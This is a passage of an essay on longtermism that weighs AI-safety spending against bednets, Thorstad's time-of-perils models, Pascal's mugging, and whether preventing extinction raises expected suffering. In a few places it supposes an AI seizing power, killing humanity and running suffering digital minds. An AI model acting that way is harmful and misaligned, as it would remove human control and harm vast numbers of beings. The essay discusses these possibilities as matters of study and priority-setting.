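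Greaves and MacAskill also consider what a longtermist would have done in the Middle Ages. Such a person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of advancing science. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can allow for possibilities nobody has thought of and still act reasonably on what we know. That is true, but the medieval longtermist could have given the same answer. This answer defends longtermists against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that their projects will work.

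Mogensen developed a more technical version of the objection in 2021, which doesn't assume that people should have exact probabilities. Someone might instead give a wide range for a project's chance of success. One option is then better than another only if it does better across the whole range. If the range for AI safety includes values so low that it would be expected to save almost nobody, then AI safety isn't better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is that wide, though they are less sure of this than they are about exact probabilities. Tarsney's model doesn't address this version because it uses exact probabilities throughout.

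This objection applies to bednets too, because saving a child's life also has unpredictable effects on later centuries. If those effects count and nobody can usefully estimate them, we don't know whether bednets do more good overall than AI safety.

### What would remain without dangerous technology?

The interventions that most clearly do more good than bednets address risks from technology that could end or permanently damage humanity's future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the usual argument therefore supports much less than many longtermists believe. It supports moving more money and talented people into reducing existential risks from technology, but it doesn't show that there are many other good ways to improve the far future, or that the far future should guide most decisions.

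So what else could a longtermist do? They consider several options:

- **Saving money for later.** A fund could grow for centuries and then pay for good projects. Greaves and Tarsney find this very plausible, although later managers might misuse the money or a government might seize it.
- **Settling space sooner.** The expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so delay lowers the maximum size of civilisation. They find this promising too.
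- **Speeding up economic growth.** They are unconvinced, because growth on Earth will eventually level off, and faster growth only gets us there sooner.
- **Improving values and institutions.** They are very uncertain. People have competed to do this for thousands of years, and there is no obvious mechanism that would make an improvement last.

The list is less encouraging for someone worried about vast suffering. Settling space sooner could multiply suffering as well as happiness. Persuading people to care about more kinds of minds seems the most relevant option, but it belongs to the category with the weakest evidence of lasting effects.

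It is also unclear how much longtermism would demand. Greaves and Tarsney consider an example where the world spends 0.001% of its income on existential risk and each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit. If an extra dollar spent on existential risk currently does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave everyone with roughly $3,600 a year to live on. They report that longtermists hold views across this whole range.

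### Is longtermism needed at all?

If extinction could come within decades, the danger to people alive today may be reason enough to prevent it, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 post comparing "long-termism" with "existential risk". Greaves and Tarsney add that if reducing technological risks is the only good way to help the far future, talking about those risks would be more informative than talking about longtermism.

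In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Shulman and Thornley test this idea with the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already uses for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war give about a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

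They propose a package of measures, including better vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They put its cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, the expected number of American lives saved is:

330 million × 0.1% × 5/9 ≈ 180,000

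US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people are willing to pay for them. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that is the benefit to Americans alive today, so the package is worth buying even if benefits to everyone else are left out.

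The discount rate and the value of a life are conservative, but the risk estimate may not be. It counts all of Ord's 10% risk from AI as risk of a catastrophe that kills most people, although Ord's figure could include takeovers that people survive. The package is supposed to remove about a twentieth of the total risk. If the true risk were a tenth as high, removing the same share would bring a benefit of only about $65 billion.

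Most of the package would still be justified despite that objection, because almost all of the money goes to measures against pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost.

Longtermism still affects how much people should be willing to pay. According to *A case against strong longtermism*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the best near-term charity if we ignore future generations. A strong longtermist would keep spending long after the benefits to living people had run out. Shulman and Thornley imagine a government that pays scientists not to develop risky technologies, trains people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild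 civilisation, and cuts pensions and parks to fund these policies, which voters wouldn't accept.

They also think the extra spending would achieve fairly little, because the best measures would already be in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other one afterwards cuts it by only another quarter of a point, even if it costs as much.

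### Who would pay to prevent vast suffering?

The same calculation works badly for s-risks. Suppose a $10 billion programme lowered the chance of vast suffering among digital minds after 2100 by 0.1 percentage points and did nothing else. It wouldn't save any Americans from an early death, so its calculated value would be zero. The method depends on what people will pay to protect themselves, and most of the victims of an s-risk don't exist yet.

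Work done for nearer-term reasons would also give some protection against large-scale suffering. Research that stops an AI from seizing power would also stop that AI from filling space with suffering minds. A dictatorship that AI made permanent would begin by oppressing people alive today, so they have a strong reason to prevent it. Digital minds might also arrive by 2050, as the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected, so someone who cared only about the next few decades could still want to protect them. But suffering on the scale of an s-risk would probably take far longer to arise, or need far more computers than people could build by then.

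Other measures would do little for anyone alive today. Examples include giving AI systems surrogate goals, so that threats are harmless, or fail-safes against the very worst outcomes. These measures resemble what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects without much benefit to the present generation. Their main example is a refuge where survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and later rebuild.

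One proposal is that governments should pay for projects such as refuges to the extent that citizens want them for moral reasons. As a precedent, the US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

People might also pay something to prevent s-risks, but factory farming suggests that they won't pay much to spare unfamiliar minds from suffering. Anyone who wants to prevent s-risks therefore has to persuade people to care about victims who may live long after everyone alive today has died. That requires some form of longtermism, though not the total view.

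## Does a high risk of extinction strengthen the case for longtermism or weaken it?

Longtermists often start by arguing that the risk of extinction is high, which seems sensible because people usually do more about a likely danger than an unlikely one. But Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) argues that this weakens their case. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably doesn't have long left, so saving it from one danger achieves much less.

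Thorstad grants the total view and the use of expected value, so his argument is meant to persuade people who already accept longtermist ethics. He starts from Ord's model in an appendix to *The Precipice*.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's chance of getting through n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is:

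v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The answer no longer depends on the level of risk. The table compares Ord's estimate of one in six, treated as a constant risk of extinction, with a risk of one in a thousand.

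| | Risk of 1/6 every century | Risk of 1/1,000 every century |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 5v | 999v |
| Value of getting through this century | 6v | 1,000v |
| Extra chance of survival from removing a tenth of this century's risk | 1 in 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of removing that tenth | 0.1v | 0.1v |

When the risk of extinction is higher, there is more risk to remove, but removing the same amount saves less because the expected future is shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

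Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so it might be fairer to compare cuts of equal size. That comparison weakens the pessimist's case further, because lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.0006v if the risk is one in six and 0.1v if it is one in a thousand.

Preventing extinction would still be very valuable. If the risk is a constant one in six per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.06v, or 600 million lives if each century holds ten billion. But it would no longer be far more valuable than everything else. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, spending $100 on AI safety saved 100 lives. With a constant risk of one in six, it saves 0.06 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. If their guess about AI safety were three times too high, the same money would save more lives if spent on bednets.

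### What if later centuries are worth more?

Future centuries might have more people living better lives. Thorstad gives formulas for several patterns of growth, and they produce these values for removing a tenth of this century's risk:

| Value of the tenth century | Constant risk of 1/6 | Constant risk of 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| v (no growth) | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 10v (linear growth) | 0.6v | 100v |
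| 100v (quadratic growth) | 6.6v | 200,000v |
| 1,000v (cubic growth) | 109v | 600 million v |

Growth makes preventing extinction more valuable on any estimate of the risk, but it raises that value far more on optimists' estimates than on pessimists'. Growth would be roughly cubic if people spread through space in all directions. Thorstad doubts that this expansion would start soon enough to matter, and most demographers expect the population to shrink.

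A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) suggested a different pattern, in which civilisation expands very quickly and then levels off. Judging by how little of the Sun's energy we use, this century might have less than a billionth of the value that later ones could reach. Suppose the value of a century jumps to a billion v after ten centuries. Even at a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has a 16% chance of surviving that long, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about ten million v. Thorstad replied that he hadn't considered this pattern and encouraged the commenter to work it out. His result therefore assumes both that the risk stays high and that no such jump is coming.

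### The time of perils

Like the astronomer Carl Sagan, Ord thinks humanity is going through a time of perils, in which we have become powerful enough to destroy ourselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it. If we survive it, he expects the risk to fall from one in six to a very low level.

Reducing extinction risk this century is worth much more if the risk is lower afterwards. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in every later century. Getting through this century is then worth 1,000v instead of 6v, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 10v instead of 0.06v. The next table shows how this value depends on the length of the dangerous period and on the risk afterwards.

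| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1v | 0.5v | 0.09v | 0.06v |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10v | 4.9v | 0.4v | 0.06v |
| 1 in a million | 10,000v | 4,800v | 310v | 1.4v |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point, if the risk is 1/6 in each dangerous century.*

Thorstad compares humanity at high risk of extinction to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

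So a longtermist who thinks the risk of extinction is high this century has to expect it to fall soon afterwards. That is an odd combination of views, because the usual reason for thinking the risk is high is that new technology is dangerous, and future technology will probably be even more powerful.

### Why might the risk fall?

**Space settlement.** A disaster on one planet might spare people on another. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at far below 1% of the total risk. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but they probably won't exist for many millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

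Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are widely spread. In the discussion of Thorstad's post, a commenter added that an engineered disease would struggle to reach Mars before the colonists heard about it, and that the number of colonies might double every century. Thorstad agreed that Covid might never have reached Mars, but he had in mind something like a virus that infects everyone silently before it becomes deadly. He also pointed out that doubling every century would produce a million colonies in 2,000 years. Settlement could also create new dangers. According to The Space Review, the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts space settlement in the same category as nuclear war.

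**Wiser institutions.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. A world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and about six times as many as India or China. Even if the risk fell twentyfold, to 1 in 120, cutting the risk by one percentage point today would be worth only 1.2v. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

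**Growing wealth.** Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model (2020) gives a more precise reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk may rise for centuries but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Finally, the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which pessimists say they have never come close to doing.

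**Protective AI.** Thorstad sets this reason aside as too large for one paper, although many longtermists rely on it most. AI makes up more than half of Ord's total risk estimate, and humanity may face this danger only once. If the first superintelligence doesn't kill us, it can probably stop a later one from doing so.

That alone isn't enough. By Ord's figures, the risk from everything except AI is still about 9% a century, and if that continued, a one-point cut now would be worth only 0.11v. The AI would have to protect people from almost everything else as well. Carl Shulman, quoted on the forum's topic page *Duration of the time of perils*, expects something like this within a few centuries. He lists cheap detection of diseases, local production that can recover from disruption, and AI police that enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Another commenter objected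 that such an AI would have to keep good values for millions of years and cooperate with AIs in distant colonies whose values might differ.

### How sure does anyone have to be?

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a stable, safe state, but the argument works with much lower odds. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 1,000v, nearly all of which comes from the 10% chance that the risk falls.

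The 1,000v is correct only if the same world could be dangerous now and safe later. Suppose instead that humanity is either permanently in great danger or permanently safe, with the same probabilities of 90% and 10%. The long-run outlook is the same, but removing 6% of this century's risk (one percentage point, if we are in danger) is worth only 0.06v, because removing a fraction f of the risk is worth f × v in both cases. One participant in the forum discussion warned against the mistake of combining the danger from one scenario with the long future from another.

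Without a good argument for such a world, Thorstad wouldn't expect people to give it even a one in a million chance. The risk would have to rise sharply, fall to almost nothing and stay there for ever, and few things in nature behave like that. He also thinks people underestimate what "for ever" requires. If the risk falls to one in a thousand but returns to one in six for one century in every ten, the one-point cut is worth about 0.6v, not 10v.

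A commenter replied that the alternatives are strange too, and that a return to low risk shouldn't be surprising because the risk was low for nearly all of human history. The commenter asked whether someone who woke from cryogenic sleep in the 41st century would expect the world to be as dangerous as it is now. Someone else pointed out that the question is slightly biased, because the sleeper could wake up only if civilisation had survived.

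A probability of one in a million seems much too low, given that many people who study AI think it could end the period of danger, either by causing extinction or by making humanity safe. But the case that humanity would then be safe for a few centuries is much stronger than the case that it would be safe for a few million years, and the largest estimates depend on it being safe for millions of years.

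### What happens to the published estimates?

Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023) applies similar reasoning to well-known calculations, including Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would save a hundred million lives. That claim assumes that humanity would otherwise last a billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about two in a million per century, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

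In the forum discussion of *Three Mistakes*, Ord replied that nobody has to bring about that fall in risk. Bostrom's calculation requires only a small chance, such as one in a million, that the risk will fall that low. It has been that low for some animals, such as the nautilus, a relative of the squid that has been around for about 500 million years.

Thorstad also examined the most-cited estimate of the value of preventing biological disasters, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017). They assumed that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by a relative 1%, and that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for a million years. They estimated the risk in three ways, and the table gives the lowest cost estimate from each.

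| Biological extinction risk per century | Published cost per year of life saved | With a total risk of 20% every century | If the spending also helps only this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| 1 in 7,100 | $18 | $7,100 | $35,000 |
| 1 in 12,500 | $31 | $12,500 | $60,000 |

Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. All the published figures are much better than that, but only one of the corrected figures is. The size of the correction depends on the assumed total risk of 20% a century. If the total risk were 1% a century, the figures in the third column would be roughly the same as the published ones.

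Ord saw no mistake here either, since a typical species lasts about a million years. Even a 1 in 400 chance of humanity lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself bring the average above a million years.

The paper's remaining criticism concerns birth rates. MacAskill imagines ten billion people on Earth at a time for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives. But birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling almost everywhere. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Bostrom's cut in extinction risk of one in a hundred million would then save about 300 lives instead of a hundred million.

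Birth rates probably won't stay the same until the last human dies. Ord thinks the number of people the Earth can support is a better guide to the distant future than current trends. Thorstad answers that groups with high birth rates are having fewer children too, and that decades of labour-saving technology haven't reversed the decline. Still, a small chance of recovery would restore most of the expected lives, just as a small chance of lasting safety does. Ord also said *The Precipice* had already made the point about high risk.

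### Does fear of extinction make people give up?

Thorstad's argument is about how much prevention is worth. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider behavior instead, and conclude that people would become more impatient if they believed extinction was likely.

In their model, each person has a risk m of dying in each period, and humanity has a risk M of going extinct. A purely selfish person cares about next period's consumption only if they live to enjoy it, so they multiply its value by (1 − m)(1 − M). Someone who cares equally about their descendants worries less about their own death, because their children can still benefit. If births exactly replace deaths, m drops out, but (1 − M) remains because extinction would kill their descendants too.

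Growiec and Prettner infer that a greater fear of extinction would make people less willing to invest in preventing it, which would make extinction more likely. They suggest this could help explain why governments spend so little on pandemics, climate change and AI risk.

The effect looks too small to explain much. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year. Growiec and Prettner report that models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, and that the average in experiments on individuals is about 33%. Adding 0.18 percentage points to either would hardly change anyone's plans.

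They also allow for an exception: people may still pay for a measure if they believe it will lower the risk. A patient with a terminal illness has less reason to save for retirement but still has strong reason to pay for a cure. The paradox therefore gives us more reason to expect people to save less for the distant future in general than to expect them to spend less on preventive measures they believe will work.

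### Pascal's mugging

Ord's reply to Thorstad keeps the large numbers by relying on small chances of an extremely long future. Ord accepts that this raises a different, "Pascallian" worry that perhaps we shouldn't compare options by expected value when most of that value comes from very unlikely outcomes.

Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) shows the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more than it contains. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Pascal hands it over because he maximises expected value.

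Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a certain, modest benefit. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that although most people find this view absurd, rejecting it is worse. If you could certainly save one life, you would presumably swap this for a 99.9% chance of saving a million, then swap that for a chance 0.1% smaller of saving vastly more. Each swap looks good, but after about 28,000 of them you have a one in a trillion chance of an unimaginably large benefit. To reject fanaticism, you have to refuse one of the swaps or say that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

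Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to base their choices on facts unrelated to those choices. Suppose someone thinks extra happiness adds less value the more happiness there is in the whole of history. They might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to gamble on a huge benefit.

The simplest way to resist the mugger is to ignore very small probabilities. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as impossible. But any large risk can be divided into small ones. If a 1% risk is split equally among 200 possible causes, each contributes a 1 in 20,000 chance, and a person who ignored every cause would ignore the whole 1%.

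Longtermists often reply that the risks they cite aren't small. One in six is the chance of dying in a game of Russian roulette. This is a good answer to someone who says extinction is too unlikely to think about, but the value of a donation depends on how much it reduces the risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

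We then have to multiply that chance by the chance that humanity goes on to have a very long future. With Shulman's better than even odds, the billion dollars has at least a 1 in 200,000 chance of securing such a future, and governments regularly spend money to reduce risks of that size. With odds of one in a million, which Ord mentions as sufficient for Bostrom's calculation, the money has a 1 in 100 billion chance, which is much closer to the mugger's offer. Whether strong longtermism is fanatical therefore depends heavily on how likely the time of perils is to end.

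In the forum discussion, Thorstad describes his strategy as making longtermists "shed zeroes". If they initially think their best project is 10¹⁵ times better than the best way to help people now, a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting safety removes five of those zeroes. Doubts about population ethics, about whether the future will be good and about tiny probabilities may remove more. This is fairer than looking for a single decisive argument, but it works only against people who started with a limited number of zeroes, because someone who accepts fanaticism can always find a small chance of a still larger future.

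### Do these objections apply to suffering risks?

Thorstad expects his models to lower the value of other ways of improving the future, since nobody knows how long the improved future will last. He is right about efforts to prevent suffering that depends on human civilisation. If an s-risk would begin in five centuries and the risk of extinction is one in six per century, there is only about a 40% chance that humans will survive long enough to cause it.

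But human extinction wouldn't necessarily end the suffering. An AI that had killed everyone could run suffering digital minds for as long as it had power. The length of the suffering would then depend on how likely it was to stop in any given century, and an AI that was good at protecting itself could make that very unlikely. The suffering would last because of the same stability that would make Shulman's future safe.

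The argument from birth rates has little force for digital minds or farmed animals. Companies or AIs could make as many copies of digital minds as they wanted, and Thorstad notes that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to filling the available space than humans would. Farmers likewise decide how many animals to breed.

The point about background risk applies only weakly to the other routes to an s-risk. If there are five independent routes with a 1% chance each, blocking one lowers the total risk by 0.96 percentage points, almost the full point. Background risk matters much only when it is high, and few people think the risk of vast suffering is anywhere near 20% a century.

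Growiec and Prettner's worry about impatience may be more serious for s-risks than for extinction. Their exception depends on people paying to lower a danger they believe in, and people who pay to prevent extinction also protect themselves. But most victims of an s-risk would be strangers who don't exist yet, so people who thought the world was about to end would have even less reason to make sacrifices for them.

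Pascal's mugging applies fully to s-risks. The mugger can threaten to torture a vast number of people instead of promising a reward, and Wilkinson's series of swaps also works with harms. The probabilities are also harder to defend for s-risks than for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill could at least guess what $1 billion spent on AI safety would achieve, but there is no agreed estimate of how likely s-risks are, let alone how much the same money would reduce them.

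## Does preventing extinction raise or lower expected suffering, and which threat should come first?

Preventing extinction leaves people able to create either a wonderful future or a terrible one. By itself, it probably raises expected suffering, because any future with people in it will contain some. It could still be well worth doing if that future also contains enough happiness, or if other beings would suffer more without us. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* points out that putting extinction first depends on assuming that survival and space settlement have a highly positive expected value.

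### How much would suffering have to count?

Some invented numbers show how the conflict works. Let extinction score 0. If humanity survives, suppose there is a 90% chance of a good future worth +100, a 1% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000, and a 9% chance of one worth nothing either way. The expected value of survival is:

0.9 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 90 − 10 = 80

If someone thinks suffering matters *w* times as much as happiness, they multiply the 10 by *w*. Survival is then worth 90 − 10*w*, which is positive when *w* is less than 9.

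This ignores the suffering that even a good future would contain. Suppose that its +100 consists of 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Expected happiness is then 99 units and expected suffering is 19, so survival stops being good once suffering counts about five times as much as happiness. Nearly half of the expected suffering comes from the good future.

The probabilities matter as much as the weight given to suffering. If the chance of the terrible future were 0.03%, the sceptic's made-up figure for an s-risk from digital minds, suffering would have to count 300 times as much as happiness before survival looked bad. If it were 13%, the worried person's made-up figure, and every other future were good, survival would be worth −43 even if suffering and happiness counted equally. Nobody has strong evidence for choosing between the two figures.

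A cap on the value of happiness makes the problem much worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which a pleasant civilisation around one star is already close to the best possible, but more suffering always makes things worse. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. A one in 10²² chance of that worst future would then make survival bad in expectation. The article therefore argues that a cap on value is a poor reason for making survival the only priority.

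### Would people use the future well?

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) begin by imagining today's world spread across many planets. Most people seem content with their lives, but most farmed animals probably have lives not worth living. For every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders, and most small animals die young.

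The model gives a positive total if it weights each being by its number of neurons, and a negative total if it weights each being by the square root of that number. A creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first weighting and a thousandth under the second. Whether spreading today's world would be good or bad can therefore depend on a choice of weighting that few people have thought about.

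Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Future people's aims could match the aims we would have after long and careful reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. Opposite aims seem unlikely, since future people would have to value exactly what we would hate. So if some of them use powerful technology to create minds in bliss and others use it to create minds in agony, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more bliss than agony.

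Carelessness is the obvious problem, since factory farms cause suffering even though they weren't built to hurt animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people pursuing other aims could do enormous harm by accident. But they argue that a mind designed for a job would produce much less happiness or misery, for the same resources, than a mind designed to be as happy or as miserable as possible. A small share of resources spent on creating happy minds might therefore outweigh the suffering caused by a much larger share spent on other aims. This argument works only if someone creates the happy minds, and only for people who think that happiness in one mind can make up for misery in another.

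Surviving now might also let humanity decide later whether to settle space, and wiser descendants could hold back if settlement looked harmful. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth fairly little, because the rulers most likely to fill space with suffering are the least likely to change their minds. In their model, the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and the option adds only 0.07.

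In a 2021 critique, Anthony DiGiovanni, who also wrote the beginner's guide to s-risks, agrees that future people will probably know more and reason better than we do. But DiGiovanni argues that cultures keen to multiply tend to outlast others, so people in the far future will probably favour spreading life even when it brings a lot of suffering. They could hold this view after careful thought and still be wrong.

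Like Althaus and Gloor, DiGiovanni argues that good futures are harder to create than bad ones because human values are complicated. Many people consider a universe of intense, mindless pleasure mildly good at best, but a universe containing only intense pain would be horrific. If that is right, a civilisation that gets a few things wrong could lose most of what would make its future good, without any suffering becoming less bad.

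That should worry even people who give suffering no extra weight, unless they think simple pleasure is enough for a good future.

### Can happiness make up for extreme suffering?

In a chapter of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill concludes that the expected value of the future is probably positive. He accepts that the worst possible future is worse than the best one is good. But he thinks the best is much more likely, because people often pursue good things for their own sake and rarely do so with bad things.

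In the invented example, he would accept that the worst future (−1,000) is further from zero than the best (+100), but argue that the best is 90 times as likely. But most of the probability lies between these extremes, where the main danger is suffering that nobody intended. Factory farming shows that suffering can be widespread even when few people want to cause it.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a more basic objection, that MacAskill never justifies subtracting suffering from happiness. Vinding doesn't think any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. He would prevent one lifetime of unrelieved torture rather than create trillions upon trillions of blissful lives. Philosophers call such a view lexical because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. In the example, *w* becomes infinite,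 so any chance of the terrible future makes survival bad.

MacAskill replied that this leads to absurd choices about risk. If preventing extreme suffering always comes first, removing a one-in-10³⁶ chance of one miserable life seems better than guaranteeing a trillion blissful ones. Vinding answered that the example mixes up the hard questions of what is valuable and how to treat tiny probabilities. He has a point, since people who simply add up happiness also reach absurd conclusions when probabilities are tiny, as Pascal's mugging showed.

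The total view implies that a world where everyone is blissfully happy is worse than one with any number of people in pure agony, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering nine times the weight doesn't avoid it, because nine times as many barely good lives would still make the second world better.

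So both sides have to accept something most people find hard to believe. That seems a reason to give each view some weight. But someone who gives Vinding's view even a little weight has to decide how to compare an infinite objection with a finite benefit, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to do that.

### Would animals be better off without us?

Some philosophers worry more about victims who already exist. Todd May argued in 2018 that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be a good thing, because people torment so many animals and will probably torment even more. Paul Taylor suggested in 1981 that other living things would most likely say "Good riddance!" to our disappearance if they could respond.

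Much of the support for this argument comes from farming. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. This is uncertain because people disagree about how bad these animals' lives are. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Some writers call these chickens' lives the most wretched of any farm animal's. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk judged their lives short and dull but still worth living, partly because the birds have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

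Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a way to resist the argument even if the chickens' lives are slightly bad. If a higher kind of well-being, such as creativity and understanding, always takes priority over a lower kind, such as bodily comfort, then no number of slightly bad chicken lives could outweigh one good human life. This is like Vinding's dictionary ordering, except that it puts the best of human life first instead of the worst suffering. This response doesn't work if the chickens' lives are much worse than that.

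Wild animals complicate things further, because people mostly affect them by reducing their numbers. Wild land vertebrates declined by an average of 28% over about forty years. Whether that counts for or against humanity depends on how good their lives were, and on how we add lives up:

| View of wild animals' lives | What human survival does, if it keeps their numbers down |
|---|---|
| Not worth living | Prevents a great deal of suffering |
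| Barely worth living, on the total view | Destroys value, possibly more than human lives add |
| Barely worth living, on a view where a life has to be better than that to improve the world | Makes the world better |

The row about the total view is a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with animals as the huge population and humans as the small, happy one. Mogensen also mentions that the Sun will grow bright enough to destroy life on Earth in roughly a billion years. Only a technological species could prevent that, so in the long run humans might increase the number of wild animals after all.

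DiGiovanni considers wild animals one of the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, because only people could ever decide to help them. But many environmentalists would oppose interfering with nature, and people might also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that they do this on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that adds one whole Earth's worth of wild animals:

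10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ Earths = 1 Earth

Even if people ended all the suffering in nature on Earth, the expected good would only equal the expected harm. This conclusion depends entirely on the one-in-a-million chance, which is a guess. If the chance is a hundred times lower, helping the animals on Earth could easily matter more.

### Who else might suffer if humans vanished?

The sum at the start gave extinction a value of zero, which assumes that nothing good or bad happens after we are gone. But an engineered disease that killed every human would probably leave most other animals alive, and they would go on being hungry, sick and hunted for hundreds of millions of years. Another intelligent species might evolve from them and settle space, or aliens might settle the region humans would have taken.

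Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this should make pessimists less hostile to human survival. Someone who expects human settlers to do more harm than good should expect even worse from settlers whose values have nothing in common with ours. DiGiovanni turned this into a simple test. Let *p* be the chance that others settle space if humans die out, and suppose that they would cause *x* times as much harm as we would. Human survival then prevents more harm than it causes only if:

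*x* × *p* > 1

If there is a one in four chance that others would replace us, they would have to be more than four times as bad as us for preventing our extinction to lower expected suffering. A species that had yet to evolve would have to be even worse, because it would start millions of years later and reach fewer galaxies.

Nobody knows whether other species would be worse than humans, because we have no other civilisation to compare ourselves with. Humans have slowly extended their concern to strangers and, to some extent, to animals, but they have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

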